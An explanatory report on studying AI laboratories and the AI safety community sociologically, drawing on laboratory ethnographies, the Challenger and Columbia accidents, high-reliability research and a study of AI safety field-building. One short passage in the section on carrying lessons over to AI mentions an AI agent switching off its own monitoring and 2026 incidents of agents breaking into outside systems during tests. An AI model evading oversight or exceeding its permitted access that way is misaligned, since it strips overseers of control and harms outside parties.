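# The social science of AI laboratories and the AI safety community, and its use against catastrophic risk

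## What is the social science of AI laboratories?

The social science of AI laboratories is the study of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and of the researchers in and around them, with the methods that sociologists and anthropologists apply to hospitals, police forces or villages. Social scientists sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn how the people building a technology decide what is true about it and what is dangerous. The field is young and small, and takes most of its methods from older studies of biologists, physicists and an earlier generation of AI programmers.

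A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are called laboratories although they also sell products. A safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, forums, charities and company staff who work on severe risks from advanced AI and see themselves as one field. Its members work to recruit, train, fund and connect newcomers, which they call field-building. They worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

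Many researchers who study the harms of AI are outside the AI safety community. Those who work on discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers mostly describe their field as AI ethics. Much of their work would count as AI safety under a simple definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider in *What Is AI Safety?*, on which a project qualifies if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The two philosophers think that many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, but that the same researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal because they picture safety as a matter of catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering. The two groups also have different origins. Safety researchers drew on philosophical arguments about superhuman machines, such as Nick Bostrom's of 2014, and on a technical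 agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. Ethics researchers have had two peer-reviewed conferences of their own since 2018.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety now are. They took 1,770 papers from the ethics conferences. The 1,780 safety papers were harder to collect because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from individual researchers and a list of 35 organisations. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so some of the literature on the dangers of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. The ethics papers focus on injustice and harms that have already happened, while the safety papers focus on what more capable systems might do. Ethics researchers often involve affected people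 in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. The ethics papers don't take up the methods safety researchers have for monitoring a model's written-out reasoning.

The two camps also share worries about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and the wording of their abstracts has grown more alike over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of that convergence. In their account, some researchers attack the other camp, some refuse to engage with it, some share a conference with it but talk past one another, and a few work together on problems that both camps recognise. They recommend this collaboration, which they call critical bridging. But they worked from titles and abstracts, and they say that bridging the communities themselves would take sociological and anthropological research that hardly exists yet.

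### From users to builders

Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people, organisations and institutions that make and use it. In practice it has focused mainly on use. In *Field Theory*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026), a former acting director of the White House science office, makes the general case for such work. She argues that AI is at once a challenge to social science's theories, an object for it to investigate and a tool for doing research. She wants social scientists to study all of AI, from the mining of minerals to the design and circulation of products. Yet most of the empirical work she surveys examines AI's use and effects rather than the people who train models. Sarah Brayne, for instance, watched Los Angeles police officers use predictive software, and economists have counted job vacancies at firms that adopt AI.

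Studying AI developers differs from studying users first in its timing. Research on users begins once a product is in use. Nelson warns that social scientists who wait until AI systems are entrenched will only be able to document the consequences. The choices that matter for catastrophic risk come earlier, and the most important is the release decision, which covers whether, when and with what limits a company makes a model available, internally or externally. Only a handful of firms make these decisions, so researchers have very few possible field sites instead of thousands, but each has far more influence.

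Researchers who study AI laboratories also usually have less power than the people they study, which anthropologists call "studying up". A welfare claimant can seldom keep a researcher out of the benefits office, whereas an AI company has lawyers, confidentiality agreements and a press department. Nelson argues that AI systems are hard to examine partly because they are complicated, but largely because companies profit from keeping them that way. If she is right, better technical tools won't solve the problem of access. A researcher can download a company's safety framework, the published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards, but would have to learn from employees whether anyone ever delayed a launch because of it.

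Nelson argues for ethnography (long first-hand observation of a group, usually combined with interviews) mainly by pointing to what it reveals about the communities that live with AI. We need a separate argument that it would reveal anything useful about the people who build AI, and the best one comes from what earlier observers found in other laboratories.

### Three studies of people who make knowledge

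Bruno Latour, a young French philosopher, spent October 1975 to August 1977 in a hormone research laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The laboratory gave him an office, free access to its archives and most of its discussions, and a part-time job as a technician, and he told everyone that he was taking notes. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which he wrote with the English sociologist Steve Woolgar, describes the scientists as an anthropologist might describe a remote tribe. The observer was struck by how much they wrote. Technicians ground up tissue and ran it through costly machines, then somebody threw away the samples and kept a sheet of figures. Latour and Woolgar coined the term "inscription device" for any apparatus that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram that scientists can use directly in an argument.

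Their most telling case concerns a substance named bombesin. A researcher they call Spencer was looking for a good test of effects on the central nervous system, and had noticed that bombesin sometimes acted like another substance, neurotensin. When he read that neurotensin altered the body temperature of rats in the cold, he tried the same test with bombesin, which he had in the laboratory. Bombesin turned out to be 100,000 times more active than neurotensin. The article sent to *Science* left out this loose analogy and made the experiment appear to follow from bombesin's importance for the nervous system, which the experiment itself had shown. Two months later Spencer himself remembered the idea as a logical one.

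Readers of the article couldn't learn why the laboratory ran that test instead of another, or how weak the reason was, though this doesn't make the result false. Readers of an AI company's safety report face the same problem. The tests it describes may be sound, but readers still won't learn from the report why staff chose them or which others they considered.

Karin Knorr Cetina, an Austrian sociologist, asked whether scientists in different fields mean the same thing by checking a result. For *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she observed particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and molecular biologists in Germany. She uses "epistemic culture" to mean the practices by which a field produces knowledge and decides what counts as known. *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, an earlier paper, takes its title from the contrast between the two groups. The physicists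 spent enormous effort on understanding their own detector, its errors and its limits. When a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it and try again without first working out what had gone wrong. Both ways of working produce good science, and scientists in each field take their own way for granted when they write journal articles.

Knorr-Cetina also found that physicists reach part of their agreement early. According to *How Superorganisms Change*, their choice of technology and participating groups helps ensure that the field cannot ignore the results, whichever way they come out. A published measurement does not show these earlier choices. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have since applied the idea of an epistemic culture to the AI safety community.

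Diana Forsythe, an American anthropologist, came closest to the subject of this report. From the 1980s she spent years as a participant observer among the builders of expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by applying rules. "Knowledge engineers" wrote the rules after interviewing the specialist. Forsythe's essays, collected after her death in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), record how these engineers talked about knowledge as a substance in the expert's head that they had to extract and put into the machine. They asked experts about their work but rarely watched them do it. When Forsythe asked the engineers about their own work, they similarly described programming and problem-solving but left out the meetings, messages and upkeep that filled much of their day. She called this habit the deletion of the social. Readers could hardly have detected it from the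 engineers' technical papers, because the engineers didn't count what they left out as work.

The habit affected the machines. One project built a system to explain migraine to patients, but its explanations ended up reflecting what doctors thought patients ought to know. Forsythe worked on that project, and the team had commissioned ethnographic research specifically to avoid this.

### What each method can establish

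An ethnographer can show that something happens, and how, but it is much harder to say how often it happens elsewhere. Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, points out that scholars routinely draw conclusions about "science" from a study of one laboratory, and that this logic doesn't hold. By the same logic, someone could measure normal gravity with a scale on Earth and conclude that normal gravity is the rule in space, because Earth is in space.

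To address this, she repeated the study more than thirty years after Latour, in a different Salk laboratory that worked on gene expression. She observed it almost weekly for about two years and conducted 21 interviews. She reports that a remarkable degree of the original study held up. This is encouraging, but only modestly so, because both laboratories were prestigious and did molecular biology in the same institute, and she arrived knowing what Latour had found. Both also differ greatly from a company with trade secrets and a release schedule.

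Access can also limit what researchers publish. Latour got into the laboratory he studied mainly because a senior scientist was generous. He and Woolgar changed names and used only anecdotes they judged unlikely to cause social or political repercussions. This did little harm to a book about how facts come into being, but in a study of whether a company is taking reckless risks, the same rule could remove the most important findings. The problem is acute for an embedded observer (an outside researcher or evaluator who works inside an organisation with agreed access), because that access depends on someone's permission.

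Interviewers can reach people who can't be observed at work, including those who have left. They learn what reasons people give, and they can compare several accounts of the same event. The weakness of interviews is that people can misremember without lying. Within two months, Spencer remembered events as neater than they had been.

Researchers can use a survey to estimate how common a view is, which they can't do through observation or interviews. But they need a known population to sample from, and the AI safety community has no membership roll. Company staff may also have reasons not to answer. And a survey records what respondents say they think or do, and Forsythe found a gap between what people say they do and what they do.

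Documents are useful evidence because anyone can check them. An analyst can establish what a company promised and when, or how thousands of papers divide by topic. But every analyst has to decide which documents to leave out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because they lacked usable data about them, though they say much of the newest safety research first appears in preprints and on blogs. Public documents have also usually been tidied in the way Spencer's article was.

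An accident inquiry can go deeper than any of these, particularly where investigators have legal power to demand internal records. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the record of a space shuttle disaster to develop the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept signs of danger as normal because earlier ones did no harm. But investigators work with hindsight. They know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the warnings that pointed to it, and they seldom examine organisations that had the same habits and no accident. Inquiries also come too late for the people harmed, and after a catastrophe in the full sense there might be no inquiry at all.

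### The claim about catastrophic risk

These reasons are enough to justify studying AI laboratories as sociologists study any other subject. A stronger claim is that studying developers is among the most useful things sociotechnical researchers could do to reduce catastrophic risk. That claim depends on three linked premises and fails if any of them is false.

The social science of AI laboratories can help reduce catastrophic risk only if the laboratories' conduct affects that risk. Conduct covers release decisions, the authority of safety teams, and what researchers who study industrial accidents call safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that govern how an organisation treats hazards. If the danger depends almost entirely on technical facts about the models, or if competition leaves every company with the same few options, better conduct at one company does little to reduce the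 risk.

Outsiders also have to be able to learn about that conduct in enough detail and soon enough to matter. The Salk scientists let Latour into their laboratory, but they had no product to protect or regulator to fear.

The findings also have to change what companies do, whether because managers act on them or because employees, governments, courts or customers force managers to. In Forsythe's migraine project, the builders wanted the ethnography and had paid for it, but their system still largely reflected the doctors' point of view.

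Even if all three links hold, a study of developers is "among the most useful" only if it reduces catastrophic risk more than most other work the same researchers could do in those years. They could instead study the users of AI systems, draft law or test models directly.

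## Did studies of other dangerous organisations make them safer?

Sociologists began to study shuttle launches, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers closely in the 1980s, so enough time has passed to see what became of their findings. The best-known study is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seven years after the book came out, NASA lost a second shuttle, and the investigators found much the same failings.

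### A seal that kept coming back damaged

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, made of steel segments stacked end to end. At each joint, two rubber O-rings had to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Neither organisation expected hot gas to reach the rings.

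NASA had a warning about the space shuttle's booster joints in 1977, four years before the first flight. When engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure, the joint opened, although their calculations had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent up, apparently without getting an answer. The Rogers Commission reconstructed this history, along with the damage on later flights, in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

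On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. Managers did not mention it at the top-level review before the next launch. By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring might lose contact as the pressure rose, and it reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many people at NASA and Thiokol continued to think of the second ring as a backup.

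After a flight in February 1984 came back with two damaged joints, Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. A ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of five thousandths, and the problem report concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". More importantly, the calculation led engineers to expect some erosion and worry only if it went past the limit, whereas until then any erosion had been a sign that the joint didn't work as designed.

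Damage was also becoming more common, partly because of NASA's own tests. To check the seal, technicians blew air into the joint, and at high pressure the air left holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could later reach the ring. At the lower test pressures, one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission that they had known about the connection between test pressure and damage.

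The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past a primary ring and heat reached the secondary one. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, and that the condition was undesirable but acceptable. On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight.

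Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why that ring hadn't cast doubt on the analysis for the other joints. He replied that the engineers had blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, which could let a bad ring pass. They had fixed the problem by using the higher pressure that made holes in the putty.

Vaughan drew the idea of normalisation of deviance from this sequence. Engineers at first treat a departure from the design as a danger, then find a reason to tolerate it, and then judge the next case by the damage they have already tolerated. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) explains why each decision looked sensible at the time. The engineers did not know why the boosters worked as they did, but most flights came back with undamaged rings, each damaged ring seemed to have its own local cause, and the repairs seemed to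 work.

The term's meaning has since changed. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes it as a process in which departures from norms such as safety protocols become ingrained. Many people now use it this way, to mean that workers get used to cutting corners. In Vaughan's account, the engineers followed the protocols closely, and the deviation was in how the rubber behaved.

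### How the warnings were lost

By mid-1985 some engineers at Thiokol were frightened. Boisjoly (1985) warned the company's head of engineering in a memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, that the success of the joint would be "a jump ball" if the April failure recurred there. In October a colleague opened a report with "HELP!" Yet the chief of NASA's astronaut office later called the joint "the secret seal", because nobody he knew had heard of the problem.

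Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary division of work hides information even when nobody intends to. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied on summaries from the groups that worked on them. They could challenge a group's analysis, but they could not see an assumption that the group no longer questioned. A briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 listed every earlier case of erosion and still recommended flying.

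The tracking records made things worse. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the joint was still unrepaired. Brian Russell, who wrote the company's internal request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". Five days before the launch the system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a clerical error, so the launch constraint did not appear as open at the final review.

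On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, 34 people in three places discussed the launch by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. Their charts contained errors, and Marshall's managers criticised them harshly. Thiokol then muted the line for a private discussion, in which its managers overruled the engineers. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it recommended launching. According to Vaughan, people at the other two sites had expected the launch to be stopped and didn't know that the engineers still objected. All but one of the engineers expected more damage to the rings but no catastrophe.

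The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had the data to make their case but didn't see it. The night before the launch, they discussed only the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no pattern. The Commission's staff later added the undamaged flights. Only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer had damage, but all four at 63°F or colder did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, which was 22°F colder than on any of those flights.

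### Mistake or misconduct

Most people who followed the inquiry believed that managers under schedule pressure had broken safety rules and risked seven lives. *Power to Explore*, the Marshall centre's official history, records the Commission's conclusion that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. The leading explanation among social scientists was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony before judgement. Astronomy magazine describes this explanation as dominant until 1996. But groupthink fits badly with a meeting at which people argued for hours.

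Vaughan had expected to write about misconduct. She studied the Commission's archive of more than 200,000 documents, including over 9,000 pages of sworn testimony, and compared what managers did with what NASA's rules required. She concluded that the supposed violations had followed the rules, and that the accident was a mistake.

In her explanation, schedule pressure still mattered, but earlier and less visibly than in the usual story. It had already made a long halt for testing seem out of the question, so nobody had to choose between safety and the timetable on the night. NASA's tradition of scientific rigour also did harm, because an engineer with a strong suspicion but no numbers had nothing he could properly present. Following every procedure then reassured people that they had done all they could.

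If she is right, threats of punishment do little, since they deter people who are weighing up whether to do wrong, and these people didn't think they were doing wrong. Researchers in an AI company could then also miss the process that mattered if they looked only for cynicism or broken promises.

But parts of the record fit her account badly. The Commission found that NASA's own rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up, and that the upper levels apparently never learned of this one. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan substituted culture for power as the explanation, and Thiokol's managers did use their authority to overrule their engineers. Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years up to 1984, when hardly anyone at NASA or Thiokol thought the erosion was an emergency, and weaker for the last six months before the launch,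 when engineers were writing that people could die.

### Columbia

Foam insulation had been falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights, although the design specification did not allow it. NASA expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so it treated foam as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster, and managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier incidents of the same kind. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch.

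Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual practice was to prove that it was safe. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven on board.

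The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devoted a chapter to the parallels between the Challenger and Columbia accidents and concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of Challenger. The Board compared the engineers' record of tolerated damage to "an elastic waistband" because it stretched to fit each larger deviation. It also noted that a trail of memos had expressed concern before Challenger, but it found no such trail about foam before Columbia. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to use documents to detect growing tolerance of damage.

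The Board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker confirmation than it looks, because she largely wrote that chapter herself as a member of the Board's staff, according to a NASA history volume (2006). Still, Ride, who served on both inquiries, herself noticed the similarities to Challenger, and NASA's files document the downgraded incidents and refused requests whether or not Vaughan's theory is right.

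Before 2003 NASA seems to have made little use of her book. Doing Sociology's *Sociology and the Space Shuttle* (2011) says the book was a staple of engineering schools but that NASA largely ignored it, though this is a blog post and so weak evidence. On the day of the accident Salon (2003) published an interview in which she said the loss paralleled Challenger, but called this speculation. She testified to the Board soon afterwards and then went to work for it.

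Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, examined how her theory spread from sociology into policy and concluded that analogy started the process. Her professional standing, her contacts and many conversations helped, but people listened because the Columbia accident resembled the Challenger accident. Her CV (2024) lists an invitation to discuss *The Challenger Launch Decision* with a panel of NASA leaders in January 2021, nearly 25 years after the book appeared.

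NASA acted on much of the Rogers Commission's advice, which came with presidential authority, so not having read the research can't fully explain its failure. It began to track trends in faults, let engineers into the whole review process and brought astronauts into management. In her chapter for the NASA volume, Vaughan explains why this wasn't enough. The Commission had wanted a central safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA set up the office, but left the safety staff at each centre under that centre's director and dependent on money from the projects they checked. Budget cuts then reduced their numbers, and deadlines for the International Space Station brought back schedule pressure. The Commission had also said little about Congress and the White House, which set the budgets.

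The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also expected its influence to fade, and warned that the vigilance that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and lost no shuttles. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had previously lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three.

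### Can any organisation run such a machine safely?

Vaughan thought both accidents were preventable, because the warning signs had built up over years. Perrow was interested in accidents that nobody could have seen coming. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he sorted technologies by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

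Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they are built into the system, though they may be rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The organisation also faces contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled obedience to a central plan. Perrow recommended giving up the worst cases, nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He didn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because one known component had failed.

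A group at Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few disasters. They spent long periods aboard American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant. On a carrier, very young crews who are replaced every few years launch and land jets on a moving deck, close to fuel and bombs. The researchers found that orders followed rank in quiet periods, but when things got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

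They called these high-reliability organisations. In a chapter of the NASA volume, La Porte lists their traits as technical competence, strict checks, spare capacity, delegated decisions and an unusual willingness to reward people for reporting errors. He adds that they need outside watchers and must value production as much as safety, since a shuttle that never launches has also failed. He thinks the least understood question is how an organisation keeps up these habits across generations.

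The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so it could not show that the habits caused the records. Failing organisations might have had many of the same habits. Aircraft carriers also get generous budgets and practise the same operation thousands of times a year.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces. They were a hard case for Perrow because they had money, discipline and no accidental nuclear detonation or launch in their history. In declassified files, Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto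 the runway to stop them.

In another case, the air force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland, as a backup in case the station's warning link failed. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. Had it hit the station, commanders could have taken the sudden silence for a Soviet attack, so the safeguard had added a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake.

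Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He added that units had reasons to hide or explain away their near misses, and that senior officers often took near misses as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte and Rochlin answered that they had described how some organisations perform well and had never promised that accidents wouldn't happen. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow's is compatible with any number of safe years, and supporters of the other theory can count each near miss as a success.

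The disagreement affects what an observer of AI laboratories could hope to do. Someone watching NASA from 1981 could have seen people learning to live with a known fault, and might have said so in time. An observer has much less chance of spotting an unforeseen interaction between parts, and if such interactions are the main danger, limits on the technology would do more good than better habits. Sagan's work also suggests that outsiders may wait decades for evidence, since much of his came from files that had been secret for that long.

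### Does safety culture predict accidents?

Psychologists have used questionnaires to test whether organisations with better habits have fewer accidents. They ask workers, for example, whether managers put safety before output. They call the shared answers the safety climate and treat it as a measurable part of safety culture. They then correlate the scores with injuries. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and −1 would mean that injuries fall at a constant rate as the score rises.

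Several teams have pooled these studies:

| Pooled analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2009 | A work group's shared climate with accidents and injuries | −0.39 |
| Christian and colleagues, 2009 | An individual's view of the climate with accidents and injuries | −0.14 |
| Clarke, 2006 | Safety climate with accidents | −0.22 |
| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | An organisation's climate with later injuries | −0.24 |
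| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | Past injuries with an organisation's later climate | −0.29 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 15 per cent for even the largest of these correlations. That is still useful, because managers can change the climate. But Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, so some of the link must come from workers lowering their opinion of a company after people get hurt. Clarke, however, found that the link held up consistently only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards, as one would expect if climate affects accidents.

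The larger problem is that these studies mostly count falls, cuts and sprains. A company can reduce these with handrails and boots and still have faulty gauges and corroded pipes that could cause an explosion. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's injury rate the year before had been far below the industry average. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this low rate had misled BP about the danger of an explosion.

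Asking the workforce had produced a much better warning. The refinery's manager had hired consultants to study its culture, and more than a thousand people took part. The consultants reported in January 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The explosion still happened two months later. The people who died had been working in temporary offices next to the unit. Two months was very little time to repair a refinery, but it was enough to move those offices.

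Nuclear plants have safety measures that fall between minor injuries and disasters, because they record unplanned shutdowns and a regulator grades them. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at nearly all American nuclear sites and found that better safety culture scores went with better performance on some of these measures in the same period, and less clearly with later performance. Nobody has comparable figures for disasters, which are too rare for this kind of analysis.

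### How far this carries over to AI

The shuttle resembles a frontier AI model in some respects. Its builders couldn't fully test it before use, learned about it by operating it, and expected faults. NASA called it operational while it was still experimental. AI companies also sell systems whose inner workings they only partly understand, and a model that has run for months without causing harm can look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

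The operating record of AI laboratories, however, is even shorter. NASA had 24 flights to learn from before Challenger, all with the same basic joint. A laboratory releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, so there may never be 24 comparable cases. High-reliability crews get good through repetition, and a safety team has less chance of that when the model it works on changes every few months. Fast change might protect against normalisation, since nobody has years to get used to a fault, but it could also speed it up. If staff judge each new model by whether it behaves worse than the one before, the baseline can move several times a year.

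AI researchers also disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control is possible at all. NASA's engineers argued about how likely the joint was to fail, but everyone agreed that a failure would kill the crew, and the official list of critical parts recorded this. The O-rings were supposed to show no erosion, so Vaughan could measure every departure from that norm. Nobody has written a comparable specification for most of what a language model does. The closest equivalent is a company's published safety thresholds, and an outsider can at least record when a company changes one and whether a model had just crossed it.

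The problem at Texas City has a fairly direct counterpart at AI companies. A company can count how often its chatbot gives an offensive or harmful answer and bring that number down. But it may learn very little from that number about whether an AI agent with access to its computers would switch off its own monitoring. More relevant incidents have begun to occur, such as those in 2026 when agents broke into outside systems during tests.

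AI companies would most like to resemble the aviation industry, but its safety record owes a lot to institutions that AI lacks. American regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. A separate agency investigates crashes, and since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. When psychologists found that junior officers often failed to challenge a captain's error, airlines developed training to correct it, and in the 1990s the regulator made such training compulsory. This is probably the clearest case of research on behaviour changing a dangerous industry, and it happened with a regulator's support.

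NASA had no such regulator for the shuttle either. It certified its own vehicle and paid the people who checked it, so the shuttle programme resembles an AI company more closely than an airline does. But NASA was a public body, and after the accident a commission could collect its files and archive them where a sociologist could read them. The two investigators who worked out how cold affected the O-rings weren't engineers, but they needed the temperatures for every flight, including those where nothing had gone wrong. Outsiders seldom get equivalent data from an AI company.

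## How does the AI safety community decide what it knows?

The AI safety community is easier to study than the companies that employ many of its members, because it does much of its arguing in public. Anyone can read its forums, forecasts and papers, so a sociologist doesn't need permission to start studying how its members came to believe that AI could kill everyone.

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang began studying the AI safety community at Princeton in spring 2022. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they ask which social, intellectual and organisational practices built the community and keep it going. The timing had to do with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, who had started giving large sums to AI safety through his Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the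 Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student she kept meeting a tight-knit group at AI events who weren't quite mainstream, and she wanted to see what the money would do for them. Some of it went to computer science professors, who used it to take a term off teaching and thought of it as a grant like any other. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt later in 2022 and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

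Ahmed and her co-authors argue that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They also argue that recruitment and research within this community reinforce each other. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future, and the study of existential risk deals with threats to humanity's survival.

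In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) recalls a talk by Sam Bowman, a computer scientist then on leave at Anthropic, who said that people from effective altruism and related groups made up the majority of those advocating AI safety. She adds that a growing number of newcomers have no connection to these groups' ideas but still have to pass through institutions shaped by people who hold them. Her point about institutions would hold even if most researchers had never read any moral philosophy.

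### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The study looks at four places where this shaping happens. Most people encounter online forums and career advice first. A student reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, looks for others to discuss it with, and finds LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, can then point the student towards a job in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By then the student's reading, friends and employer may all come from one network.

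The forums also affect whose claims count. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people become members of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. They have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Gatekeepers at academic journals can be just as clannish, but an editor can send a paper to a reviewer outside the author's circle.

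Funders hire skilled forecasters to predict, for example, when an AI model will reach a certain score on a test. According to Ahmed, when a model beats the forecast, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the attempts to make it safe, and so as a reason to fund more safety research. That inference is fair only if they also count a model that falls short as evidence against that view. A forecast with a date can be publicly proved wrong, and few movements take that risk. But people can mistake a guess for a measurement when it has been put through a simple mathematical model.

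Ahmed sorts the field's research papers into four categories: unexpected abilities in larger models, alignment, robustness against rare disasters, and a catch-all called "systemic safety". The catch-all includes privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias, so it contains much of what AI ethics researchers regard as their whole subject. Because the papers look like other computer science papers, researchers can work on the field's problems and cite its results without accepting, or even knowing, the philosophy that first made those problems seem urgent.

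Prize competitions work in a similar way. Organisers decide what counts as progress by setting a technical challenge, and they offer up to $1 million, split among the winners. Ahmed and her colleagues noticed that organisers were increasingly holding these contests at academic conferences, which gives the contests some respectability. The money may also attract programmers who have never heard of existential risk.

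### Reading or fieldwork?

The study is based on documents rather than ethnographic fieldwork. Ahmed says the team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. They then identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were supporting, and analysed what the funding produced. She mentions attending Bowman's talk, but doesn't mention interviewing people or observing them at work. She told Hendrix that the research was almost like writing "a contemporary history", which seems fair.

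Documents can show that a path from forum to job exists, but not how many people take it or what they think as they do. The knowledge engineers Forsythe studied left half their working day out of their own descriptions, and there is no reason to expect forum posts to be more complete. Tracing funding also affects which researchers a study finds. Researchers whom those funders didn't pay were less likely to be included, so it isn't surprising that those who were included shared many of the funders' ideas. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) announced a talk in which Ahmed would also present unfinished research on how alignment researchers do their jobs. Research of that kind could supply some of what the documents leave out.

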